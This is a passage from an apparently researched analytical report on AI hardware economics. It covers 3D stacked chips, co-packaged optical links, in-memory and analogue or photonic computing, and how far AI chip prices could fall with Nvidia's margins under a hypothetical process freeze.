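In December 2025 researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Pennsylvania and MIT presented a chip of this kind, made by the American foundry SkyWater on an old 90/130 nm process. Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025) describes a bottom layer of silicon transistors beneath carbon nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which stores bits as changes in electrical resistance. SkyWater built the upper layers at no more than 415°C. Compared with a flat chip that also had resistive memory,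 the design read data four times as fast and did four times as much computing in the same area, with no added delay.

Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) reports a roughly fourfold gain in early hardware tests. Simulated versions with more layers were up to 12 times as fast on AI workloads, including some derived from Meta's Llama models. The researchers also see a path to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in the product of energy and running time, but no hardware has come close to that.

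The announcement also calls the chip the first of its kind to show clear performance gains and come from a commercial foundry. The measured gain is new, but foundry production is not. Years earlier, Max Shulaker of MIT had shown engineers a wafer with nanotube transistors and resistive memory, which he called the first monolithic 3D chip made in a foundry, IEEE Spectrum reported.

The 2023 study by Srimani and colleagues shows where such gains come from. In their flat design, the memory cells sat in the upper wiring layers, but the transistors that switched them filled the silicon underneath. Moving those transistors to a nanotube layer freed enough silicon for eight computing units instead of one, each with its own path to memory. In simulation, the stacked design ran image-recognition models 5.7 to 7.5 times as fast, using almost the same energy per task. It used a 130 nm process and ran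 at 20 MHz, roughly a hundredth of a modern GPU's clock rate.

Heat limits this approach less than it limits stacked logic, because the upper layers do little work. Srimani and colleagues found that the hottest part of the chip gave off only 1% more heat per unit of area. But a chip that uses the same energy in about a sixth of the time must draw about six times as much power overall. The extra power is harmless at 20 MHz, but a modern AI chip would need much stronger cooling.

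Unlike bonding, monolithic stacking could lower the cost of a given amount of computing, because the extra layers don't need a second wafer. A chip that is four times as fast delivers more computing per dollar if it costs less than four times as much. However, the sources compare chips of equal area, not equal cost, and their flat baseline chip is not a modern GPU. Nobody has yet shown the same gain on a process anywhere near as dense as the ones Nvidia uses.

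The freeze's ban on stacking transistors within a die would matter only for chips made on or near the densest process. A 130 nm chip could have many layers of transistors and still fall far below the density cap.

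## How much would optical links between chips contribute?

Larger packages and stacking bring dies closer together, but the biggest models run on thousands of packages that have to exchange data, which optical links carry as light. Unlike chips that compute with light, these links do no arithmetic, so they can only help a cluster use more of the speed its chips already have or make its network cheaper to buy and run.

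### Why models spread over many chips

A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill the memory of more than three of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Training needs even more memory because the chips must also store intermediate results. Each chip can hold a slice of every matrix, or a few of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, and pass partial results to the others. Engineers can also train several copies of the model on different text and combine their corrections to the weights in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every chip the sum of all the chips' numbers.

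Copper wires join the GPUs in one or two racks into a tightly linked group (the "scale-up" network), and a slower, mostly optical network joins the groups (the "scale-out" network). The links between groups run from 1 metre to 2 kilometres, according to *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026). In Nvidia's Blackwell systems, a GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second to the other 71 GPUs in its group but only 100 to the rest of the cluster (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, SemiAnalysis, 2026).

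### What limits copper

An electrical signal fades as it travels along a wire, and fades faster at higher signalling rates. At 224 gigabits a second per lane, a plain copper cable reaches about one metre, and at 448 gigabits engineers expect it to reach only tens of centimetres, according to *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025). They work for Lightmatter, which sells optical links. Patel and colleagues put copper's maximum reach at two metres. Circuits that clean up the signal can extend the reach to three metres but use an extra 1.1 picojoules per bit, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli, 2026).

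With copper links, designers therefore have to pack a whole group of chips into one or two racks, which makes the racks hard to power and cool. Space at the edge of the package is also scarce. Doubling a package's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the length of its edge, where outgoing links compete with memory stacks for space. The larger packages that TSMC plans will make this shortage worse.

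### From electricity to light and back

Most optical links today use pluggable modules, which slide into the front of a switch, the machine that routes data between chips. The switch chip sends an electrical signal across 15 to 30 centimetres of circuit board to the module. At 200 gigabits a second, the signal can lose 22 decibels on the way, so less than a hundredth of its power arrives. A processor inside the module repairs the signal, and a modulator varies a steady laser beam to match the data. The light travels through a glass fibre to a detector, which turns it back into current, and a second processor cleans up the result.

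Co-packaged optics puts the modulators and detectors in the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres or less and cuts the loss to about 4 decibels, so 40% of the power arrives and the link no longer needs the extra processors. The lasers stay outside the package so that technicians can replace them. In Nvidia's first such switch, each of 18 removable light sources feeds eight ports, according to Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*. One fibre can also carry several colours of light at once. Lightmatter modulates up to 16, each with its own tiny silicon ring.

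A third design, the linear pluggable module, is still removable but has no processor, so the switch chip repairs the signal. The table gives Lightmatter's estimates of energy use, in picojoules per bit.

| Link | Circuits on the chip | Module or optics, with laser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copper, up to about 1 m | 5 | none | 5 |
| Ordinary pluggable module | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Linear pluggable module | 5 | 8 | 13 |
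| Co-packaged optics | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Lightmatter's optics, stacked under the chip | 1 to 2 | 2.3 | 3.3 to 4.3 |

Meta's tests support the middle rows. Patel and colleagues report that Meta found a pluggable module carrying 800 gigabits a second drew about 15 watts (about 19 picojoules per bit), while the optics and laser in a co-packaged Broadcom switch drew 5.4 watts (about 7 picojoules per bit) for the same traffic. The last row is based only on the vendor's claims.

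The table also shows co-packaged optics barely ahead of linear modules. Andy Bechtolsheim, co-founder of the switch maker Arista, has used the same point to argue for linear modules, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025).

Co-packaged optics costs less to make than pluggable modules, but it may not be cheaper to buy. Patel and colleagues estimate that a switch with 115 terabits a second of capacity needs $72,000 of pluggable modules, or $35,000 to $40,000 of co-packaged optics and lasers. If the switch maker adds a 60% margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the co-packaged parts.

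### What had shipped by late 2026

Co-packaged switches were on sale by late 2026, but only for the network between groups. In July TrendForce reported that Nvidia was shipping them to selected partners and Broadcom was shipping small volumes, according to *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. TrendForce expected large volumes in 2027 and 2028. The bottlenecks it identified were the yield of the optical parts, the supply of photonic chips, and advanced packaging, which AI chips also need.

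Nvidia announced full production of the Ethernet version of its co-packaged optics switch in August. TSMC makes the photonic chips, SPIL packages them, Lumentum and TFC supply laser parts, and Foxconn assembles the switches, according to 张's *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*. The first customers are CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達點火 開啟AI矽光時代*.

Nvidia claims much larger gains from co-packaged optics than buyers have measured. Its *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* promised 3.5 times the power efficiency and ten times the resilience of pluggable modules, and by August the company was claiming five times the efficiency. These ratios seem to describe the optics alone, because Lambda's figures show a whole switch drawing 3.95 kilowatts with co-packaged optics instead of 7.0 with pluggable modules, a saving of 44%.

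In November Lambda, which rents out GPUs, announced that it had connected more than 10,000 of them through Nvidia's co-packaged switches. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, which reproduces the company's release, reports that throughput in Lambda's benchmarks was the same as with ordinary modules. Delays were 3.8% shorter within a rack and 10.1% shorter across the largest unit tested, and the optics ran at 36°C instead of 51°C. Lambda is a launch customer and worked closely with Nvidia, so this is not an independent test. The release also repeats Nvidia's claim of "up to 15x higher reliability" but gives no failure counts.

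Lambda estimates that the power saved in a cluster of 10,368 GPUs could run 470 more. Its estimate uses a saving of 3.05 kilowatts per switch, or 21 watts per port, which is the difference between the 30 and 9 watts that Nvidia advertises. With the saving of about 10 watts that Meta found, the same method gives roughly 210 extra GPUs, or 2%.

Links within groups of accelerators are still almost entirely copper. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia plans to keep using copper for these links into 2027 and 2028. An executive at Marvell, which designs networking chips, expects optics placed near the chip, outside its package, to reach the market in 2027 or 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI 下一戰轉向光互連 邁威爾：NPO 2027至2028年進市場*. Marvell is still exploring optical links at the accelerator itself. Huawei already links 384 accelerators into one group optically, but with ordinary pluggable modules.

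One reason for the delay is that co-packaged optics are harder to repair. Technicians can swap a pluggable module in service, but a fault in co-packaged optics may mean replacing the whole package or board. Yi and Wilkerson (2026), in *3D optoelectronics and co-packaged optics*, also point out that the resonant parts drift when their temperature changes by a few degrees, which makes them difficult to use beside a hot AI chip. Meanwhile, pluggable modules are improving. In October, Nvidia and Cisco announced a new type with about 1.3 times the power efficiency, according to Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Cisco Introduce New Pluggable Optics Form Factor*.

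### The most a better network could add

The gain from faster links depends on how long chips wait for one another. *Defying Moore* cites an estimate by Klenk and co-authors that perfect all-reduce would improve performance by 10 to 40%. The share of time lost to communication is then

share = 1 − 1/speedup,

or 9% to 29%. Halving the wait would make training 1.05 to 1.17 times as fast.

Cheaper networks would help too. Patel and colleagues put networking at 15% of the cost of a large Blackwell cluster with three layers of switches, so halving it would cut the total by 7.5%. Saving electricity would matter less. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta allotted 8% of the power in its cluster of 83,000 Blackwell GPUs to the network, up from 6% in the previous generation. Electricity was about a tenth of the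 lifetime cost in the earlier example of a $30,000 chip, so halving the network's 8% share would save about 0.4% of that cost. Halving it would be worth more where a site cannot get more power, since using 4% less power per GPU leaves room for about 4% more GPUs.

| Case | Training speed | Cluster cost | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-packaged switches as sold in 2026 | unchanged | 3 to 7% lower | 3 to 8% higher |
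| Half the waiting, half the network cost | 1.05 to 1.17 times | 7.5% lower | 13 to 26% higher |
| A free network with no delay | 1.1 to 1.4 times | 15% lower | 29 to 65% higher |

The first row combines Lambda's finding of equal throughput with the cost savings that Patel and colleagues estimate. The larger saving assumes that operators can remove a layer of switches. A network with L layers of k-port switches can connect

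2 × (k/2)ᴸ

GPUs. Two layers of 128-port switches connect 8,192 GPUs, while two layers of 512-port switches connect 131,072. Nvidia's largest co-packaged switch has 512 ports.

At the long-run growth rate of 30% a year, the gain in the second row equals six to eleven months of progress, and the gain in the third row equals one to two years. Both are one-time gains. Better reliability could add to them. Preventing every restart in Beam's training run, described earlier, would have raised its output by at most 17%, and many restarts are unrelated to the network.

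The estimate by Klenk and co-authors covers only all-reduce. Mixture-of-experts models also need every chip in a group to exchange data with every other chip, and Bernadskiy and colleagues cite research in which this exchange took 47% of a forward pass's time, even over fast copper links. Eliminating the exchange time entirely would make the forward pass 1.9 times as fast.

### Many chips acting as one

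Optics could do more for the links within a group, because optical links can run from rack to rack without losing speed. Bernadskiy and colleagues modelled the training of mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters, and found that groups with eight times the total bandwidth of a copper design would finish 2.7 times as fast. No one has built such a system, and Lightmatter sells the parts for it. If the whole gain came from faster communication, the copper design must have spent at least 63% of its time communicating, more than twice the upper figure implied by Klenk's estimate. The result may hold for models that run poorly over copper links, but engineers can also choose models that communicate less.

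Energy determines whether large optical groups are practical. A Rubin GPU exchanges 14.4 terabits a second with its group. That would take 72 watts at 5 picojoules per bit, 173 watts with co-packaged optics at 12 picojoules, and 288 watts at 20 picojoules, which is about what ordinary modules use.

Some advocates also want the chips in a group to pool their memory. This lets them hold a larger model, which is why two H100s did so much better than one in the earlier example. But two chips can share a model over copper, and larger groups gain less from each added chip. Pooled memory also can't replace fast local memory, because Rubin reads its own memory at 19.2 terabytes a second and its neighbours' at no more than 1.8. Matching the local speed over Lightmatter's links would take about 660 watts per GPU, on top of the 470 watts that Rubin's own memory would draw.

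Under a freeze, optical links between chips would matter most to buyers who need more speed than one rack can provide. Suppose a company can get only chips that are a third as fast as the best ones. It would need 216 of them to match 72 of the best, and copper can't link that many at full speed. Optics would let the company link them, but it would still have to pay for all 216. It would get more performance per dollar only if each weaker chip, including its share of the extra links, cost less than a third as much as one of the best chips.

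Faster links would also keep communication delays from limiting the gains from other improvements. Suppose a chip spends 20% of its time waiting for other chips, and better memory and design double the speed of everything else. The program then runs 1.67 times as fast, and waiting takes up a third of its running time. If the links also become twice as fast, the program runs twice as fast as it did originally. Designers can keep raising the bandwidth of optical links by using more fibres, more colours per fibre and faster modulators. TSMC plans to increase the speed of its optical engines from 1.6 to 6.4 and then 12.8 terabits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia outlines plans for using light for communication between AI GPUs*.

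### Would a freeze reach optics?

A limit on transistor density would not affect the photonic parts. The light in these links has a wavelength of about 1,310 nanometres, so the channels that guide it through silicon are hundreds of nanometres wide, and makers can print them on old equipment. Yi and Wilkerson note that the photonic, driver and logic dies in a co-packaged system are made on different process nodes and at different foundries. The lasers are made from materials other than silicon. High-speed modules use indium phosphide, and the Marvell executive says its supply is growing more slowly than demand.

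However, switch chips are logic, so a freeze would hold them at today's best transistor density. Makers could still build bigger switches by using more silicon. Nvidia's 512-port model already combines four switch chips in one box, which gives it four times the capacity of a single chip without denser transistors.

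## Could computing inside memory or with analogue signals get around the limit?

Optical links speed up traffic between chips, but a chip generating text also spends a lot of energy fetching numbers from its own memory. Doing the arithmetic where the numbers are stored would avoid many of those fetches.

### What a fetch costs

Ma and Patterson's figures imply that HBM4 uses 3 picojoules per bit, so fetching one 8-bit weight takes about 24 picojoules. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more memory, draws 700 watts and does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity. Even if all that power went into arithmetic, a multiplication and an addition together would take 0.7 picojoules, so the fetch uses about 35 times as much energy. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), a survey, estimates that the gap for language models is roughly a hundredfold when the slower links inside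 a server are included.

The gap narrows when many users share each read of the weights. In the earlier example of a Rubin chip serving 109 users, each step read 70 GB of weights and 218 GB of caches, so doing the arithmetic on the weights elsewhere would raise the chip's output to at most 1.3 times its current level. In the mixture-of-experts example, with 50 users, each token needed 14 GB of weights and 2 GB of cache, so the same change could raise output up to eightfold. The models that would gain most therefore also need the most memory.

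### Digital processors in or beside memory

Memory makers have tried putting small processors on memory dies. Samsung did this with HBM, SK hynix with graphics memory, and UPMEM with ordinary memory modules. These processors can read the memory next to them without sending the data off the die, which Ma and Patterson estimate gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt.

Ma and Patterson still think that putting processors on the memory die suits data centres badly. A memory process makes slow, power-hungry logic, and the die can tolerate little extra heat. Programmers must also split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely need to exchange data, which means more than a thousand pieces for a 70 GB model. They prefer to keep the processor on a separate die beside or beneath the memory, where each piece can be 16 to 32 GB and the same model needs only three to five. This gives 2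 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt. The simplest version puts the arithmetic in the base die of an HBM stack, which leaves the bandwidth unchanged but cuts the power two- to threefold.

IBM's research chip NorthPole spreads memory among its arithmetic units instead. Its 256 cores each have a multiplier and 0.75 MB of memory, and the weights and caches never leave the chip. GlobalFoundries makes it on a 12 nm process, with 22 billion transistors on about 800 square millimetres. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) compares how a language model with 3 billion parameters runs on 16 of these chips and on several Nvidia GPUs made on much denser processes.

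| Chip | Users at once | Tokens a second per card | Milliseconds per token for each user | Tokens a second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.5 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| L4 | 64 | 1,381 | 46 | 19.2 |
| NorthPole | 28 | 1,772 | 1.0 | 42.2 |

IBM's headline figure, that NorthPole is 72.7 times as energy-efficient as a GPU, comes from a comparison with an H100 serving a single user. NorthPole is 9 times as efficient as the same H100 serving 16 users, and 2.2 times as efficient as the L4, a small low-power GPU. The comparison also favours NorthPole because IBM counted only the cards' power, used the same power figure for the GPUs at every load, and ran NorthPole with 4-bit intermediate results while the GPUs used 16-bit ones. NorthPole was still nearly as accurate, scoring 0.292 on a programming test against the GPU's 0.300.

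A year later IBM measured a whole system. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model running on 84 cards in six servers, with the same average accuracy as the original model on 19 benchmarks. The system drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 9,600 tokens a second for 28 users, or just under one token a second per watt. That is about a fortieth of the earlier figure, although the model was less than three times as large.

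The servers, fans and larger model explain part of the drop, and idle hardware probably explains the rest. Each user's next token passes through the cards one after another, so 28 users can keep only about a third of the 84 cards busy. Scaling the H100's result by model size suggests that about eight H100s, rated at 5.6 kilowatts excluding their server, would match the NorthPole machine's output, but each user would wait about five times as long for a token. NorthPole's advantage here is speed for each user, with little or no saving in energy.

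NorthPole probably isn't much cheaper either. At the wafer prices in *Defying Moore*, the wafers for 84 NorthPole dies cost about five times as much as those for eight H100 dies. But NorthPole needs no HBM, which costs about three times as much as the logic in a B200, so the total costs might be roughly equal.

Capacity is the bigger problem. The 84 cards can serve 28 users with 2,048 tokens of context each, or 14 users with 4,096. By the same trade-off, one user with a document of about 57,000 tokens would fill the whole machine. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-parameter model would take 440 cards in two racks, though its 4-bit weights would fit in the memory of one H100. They argue that many businesses will do well with models under 10 billion parameters. Ma and Patterson point out that Cerebras and Groq, which also began with everything in on-chip memory, later had to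 add external memory.

### Multiplying with voltages and currents

An analogue crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing that acts as a tiny resistor. Each device's conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it, represents one weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is its voltage times its conductance, so each device multiplies an input by a weight. The currents in each column add up in a shared wire. Here is a grid of two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA).

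| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 30 µS gives 6 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 20 µS gives 2 µA | 5 µS gives 0.5 µA |
| Total current | 4 µA | 6.5 µA |

The two totals are the product of a 2 × 2 matrix and a vector, which a digital chip would compute with four multiplications and two additions. A grid with 512 rows and 256 columns does 131,072 multiplications in one step without fetching any weights. Conductances can't be negative, so designers represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices.

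The largest recent step is in capacity. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), from IBM and Micron, bonded a 14 nm logic die onto a wafer of flash memory with many layers of cells. Most of the earlier chips they compare it with were small. The efficiency figures cover the array and its supporting circuits, not the rest of a working computer.

| Memory device | Logic process | Weights held | Trillion operations a second per watt | Test and accuracy lost (percentage points) |
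|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered flash, 2026 | 14 nm | 24 million | 4.2 | Images, 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Phase-change, 2023 | 14 nm | 8.5 million | 20 | Speech, 0.9 |
| Phase-change, 2023 | 14 nm | 4 million | 9.8 | Images, 0.9 |
| Resistive, 2025 | 65 nm | 64,000 | 20.7 | Handwritten digits, 1.6 |
| Older flash type, 2022 | 40 nm | 76 million | 5.2 | Human poses, not given |
| On-chip memory, 2026 | 16 nm | 128,000 | 62.8 | Not given |

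The last row leaves out the energy used to reload weights, which happens constantly with a memory that small. By the same comparison, the layered flash holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, about 70 times as many as the denser phase-change chip. A 70-billion-parameter model would fill about 17 flash-backed dies the size of an H100, compared with about 1,300 phase-change dies of that size.

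The flash array's energy efficiency is less impressive, at 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt with errors like those of 3-bit weights. That is only about 1.5 times the efficiency of an entire H200 at its peak 8-bit rate. The flash saves energy mainly because it never fetches the weights. The next table compares energy per token for the 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and a 2 GB cache per user, assuming the GPU's memory takes as much energy to read as HBM4.

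| Energy per token (millijoules) | Fetching weights | Arithmetic on weights | Reading caches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, one user | 1,680 | 49 | 48 | 1,777 |
| GPU, 45 users | 37 | 49 | 48 | 134 |
| Flash array, any number of users | 0 | 33 | 48 | 81 |

For a single user, the flash would use about a 22nd of the GPU's energy, but with 45 users sharing the GPU it would save only 40%. That 40% saving would make a chip that costs $30,000 and uses $3,500 of electricity about 4% cheaper to own. The flash row also leaves out the energy for moving results between arrays.

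### What eats the gains

A digital chip can't use a current of 6.5 microamperes until a converter turns it into a number. The converters in IBM and Micron's chip let the current fill a small capacitor repeatedly and count the fills. Each extra bit of precision means distinguishing differences half as large, which takes twice as many counts. If random noise sets the limit, each extra bit takes four times as many readings, because averaging four times as many only halves the random error. Four extra bits therefore take between 16 and 256 times the energy.

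Adding up 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights exactly takes 21 bits, far more precision than is practical, so designers accept some error. They can also spread each conversion over more multiplications by using longer columns, but longer columns carry more current, and the voltage lost along the wires distorts the result. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "ADC wall" because analogue-to-digital converters (ADCs) can take more energy and area than the analogue arithmetic they serve. The researchers would like chips to stay analogue from input to final output, but errors would then build up from layer to layer.

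Devices also vary, and their conductances drift. If the 30 µS device in the example slipped to 27 µS, column B would read 5.9 instead of 6.5, a 9% error. According to Ulmann and colleagues, each chip differs, so engineers can't train a network once and copy its weights to every chip. They have to fine-tune it for each chip and recalibrate as the devices drift.

Designers can recover accuracy by repeating the work. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, by Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, reviews methods such as splitting each number into slices that separate arrays handle, and correcting an approximate answer step by step. Zuo, Wang and colleagues at Peking University combined these two methods in a 40 nm device, described in *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (2025). The device finds the unknown x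 in an equation Ax = b, where A is a matrix. One circuit finds a rough answer in about 120 nanoseconds. Other arrays multiply that answer by A to measure the remaining error, and the first circuit then solves for a correction. Each round adds about 3 bits of precision, so the answer reaches 24 bits after nine or ten rounds. Solving one problem with a 4 × 4 matrix of 12-bit numbers took 288 analogue matrix-vector multiplications.

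According to a news story carried by Peking University (2025), the chip could, "with future improvements", run 1,000 times faster than processors such as the H100. The research article compares the chip with a single core of the H100, which does a few billion operations a second. A thousand times that is a few trillion, less than a tenth of the 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second that a whole H100 can do. Zuo and colleagues scale the GPU's speed down to one core on the grounds that its throughput rises in proportion to its number of cores. The largest matrix they solved was 16 × 16. Using the speeds they measured, they project about a tenfold speed advantage over one core on a 128 × 128 matrix, and three to five times the energy efficiency. The thousandfold figure also assumes faster amplifiers and a single solving array 16 times as wide as the one they built.

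Generating text relies on matrix multiplication and rarely requires solving equations, so the solver would mainly help AI with training methods that invert matrices. Zhong Sun, who helped design the solver, also contributed to a survey by Ulmann and colleagues a year later. They warn that matrix equations highly sensitive to small changes amplify device errors, and that practical arrays are limited in size.

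Language models add another difficulty because the attention step multiplies numbers from the newest token by a cache that grows with every token. Rewriting crossbar devices is slow, takes a lot of energy and wears them out. IBM and Micron's flash is an extreme case, since a tester has to set the devices one by one and disconnect the logic die to protect it from the high voltage. Narayanan and colleagues therefore propose keeping the weights in flash and the caches in ordinary memory, which would not reduce the 48 millijoules for caches in the table.

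Training is harder still because it changes every weight repeatedly. Small mismatches between analogue circuits also corrupt the calculation of how each weight should change. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation. The circuit settles once with its outputs free and once with them nudged towards the right answer, and each weight changes according to how the voltage across its own device differs between the two states. This tolerates imperfect devices but still requires constant rewriting. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), another survey, suggests using analogue chips for running models and perhaps light fine-tuning, and conventional chips for full training.

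### Computing with light

Some optical processors represent each input by the brightness of a beam and each weight by the share of light that a modulator lets through. A beam of brightness 0.2 that meets a modulator set to 50% comes out at 0.1. A detector adds up the beams that reach it. Other designs split and recombine beams so that they reinforce or cancel each other, and set the weights by adjusting the timing of the waves. Light takes almost no time to cross the chip, and the chip doesn't have to charge wires for every calculation.

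In 2025 Lightmatter, which makes optical links, described in *Nature* a processor with four optical and two electronic chips. According to Physics World, it does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, and it ran the image network ResNet and the language model BERT about as accurately as digital chips. Science News' *New computer chips do math with light* reports that it also ran large language models. The processor does about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, while the H100 card in the *Defying Moore* comparison does 2.2 trillion at its rated power and is made on a process that a freeze would still allow. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025), also in *Nature*, describes another optical processor and emphasises its short delays.

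*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack-mounted system built around a grid with nine inputs and three outputs. It recognised 98.1% of handwritten digits and 72.0% of objects in a sample of 400 pictures. Its results were off by 19.4% on average in a single pass, and averaging four passes cut this to 10.9%. The team measured the typical noise and trained the networks digitally to tolerate it, so the system did not need retraining for each device, unlike the chips that Ulmann and colleagues describe.

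They project that the system would draw 2.5 watts in continuous use, almost all of it in converters and amplifiers. That gives 22 billion operations a second per watt, about a 130th of the H200's 8-bit rate without sparsity. A larger grid would be more efficient, because doubling its width quadruples the number of multiplications but only doubles the number of converters. If the converters' power per channel stayed the same, a grid would need about 600 inputs and 600 outputs to match the H200's operations per watt. Researchers have so far built grids of this type up to 32 × 32.

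Computing with light also doesn't avoid the memory wall unless the optical grid can hold the whole model. Setting the 27 weights on Meyer's grid takes 62 milliseconds, mostly because its control electronics are slow. The last layer of the object-recognition network has about 82,000 weights, so loading it piece by piece would take at least three minutes. Faster electronics would cut that time, but the weights would still have to come from ordinary memory, as they do in a GPU.

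### Five years and fifteen

None of these designs needs a dense process, so a node freeze would not affect them. Digital logic beside the memory is the most likely to lower costs within five years, since Ma and Patterson's objections concern processors on the memory die. Putting the arithmetic in HBM base dies would save 235 to 310 of the 470 watts that Rubin's memory draws, cutting the cost of owning a $30,000 chip by about 3%. Designs that stack memory directly on logic could do more by raising bandwidth. If they doubled bandwidth and made the system 20% more expensive, performance per dollar would be 1.5 times as high for a program that waits for memory 90% of the time and slightly lower for one that waits 26% of the time. Heat will limit how much logic can sit under a memory stack. Over fifteen years this approach could keep improving as engineers make the connections denser, but much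 of that gain would overlap with the gains from faster stacked memory.

Analogue crossbars will probably not make data-centre AI noticeably cheaper within five years. The largest network in the IBM and Micron test has 11 million weights, and the researchers did part of its calculation in software. The crossbars' fifteen-year prospects are better, because layered flash removed the worst capacity problem. Narayanan and colleagues expect layered flash to "enable much larger models, from the edge to the cloud", and Ma and Patterson note that flash capacity still doubles every three years. Extra layers hold more weights but don't do more arithmetic, since each array uses one layer at a time. The 1.3-fold limit for an ordinary large model and the eightfold limit for a mixture of experts therefore assume enough arrays to keep up, at no extra cost, so a realistic gain would be well below both. Phones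 and other small devices may benefit sooner, because they serve one user and can't share each fetch of the weights among several.

Optical computing has the weakest case on cost. It would replace the logic dies that do the arithmetic, which make up less than 15% of a B200's production cost. Even free optical arithmetic would save less than that unless it also ran much faster than the silicon it replaced and memory could keep up. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* presents the company's own processor as a look at what may come in the future and says that today's problem is connecting millions of chips.

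## How far could prices fall with no technical progress?

Performance per dollar also rises when an unchanged chip gets cheaper. For example, Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's H100 at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, so a dollar bought 15% more computing after two years, or about 7% more each year. How much further an unchanged chip's price could fall depends mostly on how far it is above the cost of production.

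### What the price of a B200 pays for

The table sets Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200 against a price of $32,000.

| Part | Cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 9% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Logic and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 3% |
| Two logic dies | $900 | 3% |
| Board, power parts, final assembly and testing | $500 | 2% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $25,600 | 80% |

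Nvidia does not publish these costs, so Epoch AI estimated them with a simulation that drew each uncertain input from a range, such as $14 to $17 for a gigabyte of memory and 40 to 70% for the yield of the logic dies. The estimate leaves out research, software and the server around the chip. For all the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in late 2025, Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up 15% of component spending, logic 13%, other parts 10% and memory the rest.

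### What competition could do

The gross margin is the share of the price left after production costs, so

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin).

A chip sells for five times its cost at an 80% margin and 1.7 times its cost at 40%. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 80% to 40%, a B200 would sell for about $10,700, and buyers would get three times the peak performance per dollar of purchase price from the same chip.

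The starting margin may be below 80%, because Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips inside servers and racks, which probably have lower margins. Its company-wide gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects 71 to 72% in the next quarter. A fall from that level to 40% would cut prices only 2.1-fold.

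Google and Amazon already avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's peak performance per dollar, while Nvidia's GB200 offers 1.8 times. To match the TPU, Nvidia would have to cut the GB200's price by a factor of 3.3. If its margin is now 80%, that would leave a margin of about a third. A 40% margin is therefore conceivable, but the TPU figure excludes Google's design costs and any profit it would want from an outside customer. Google and its partner Broadcom have only recently started selling TPUs to outsiders.

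To undercut Nvidia, rivals also need memory and packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia took 69% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025 and 58.5% of TSMC's capacity for the packaging that AI chips use. Nvidia's commitments to buy future supplies and capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier, and the company attributed the latest rise mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

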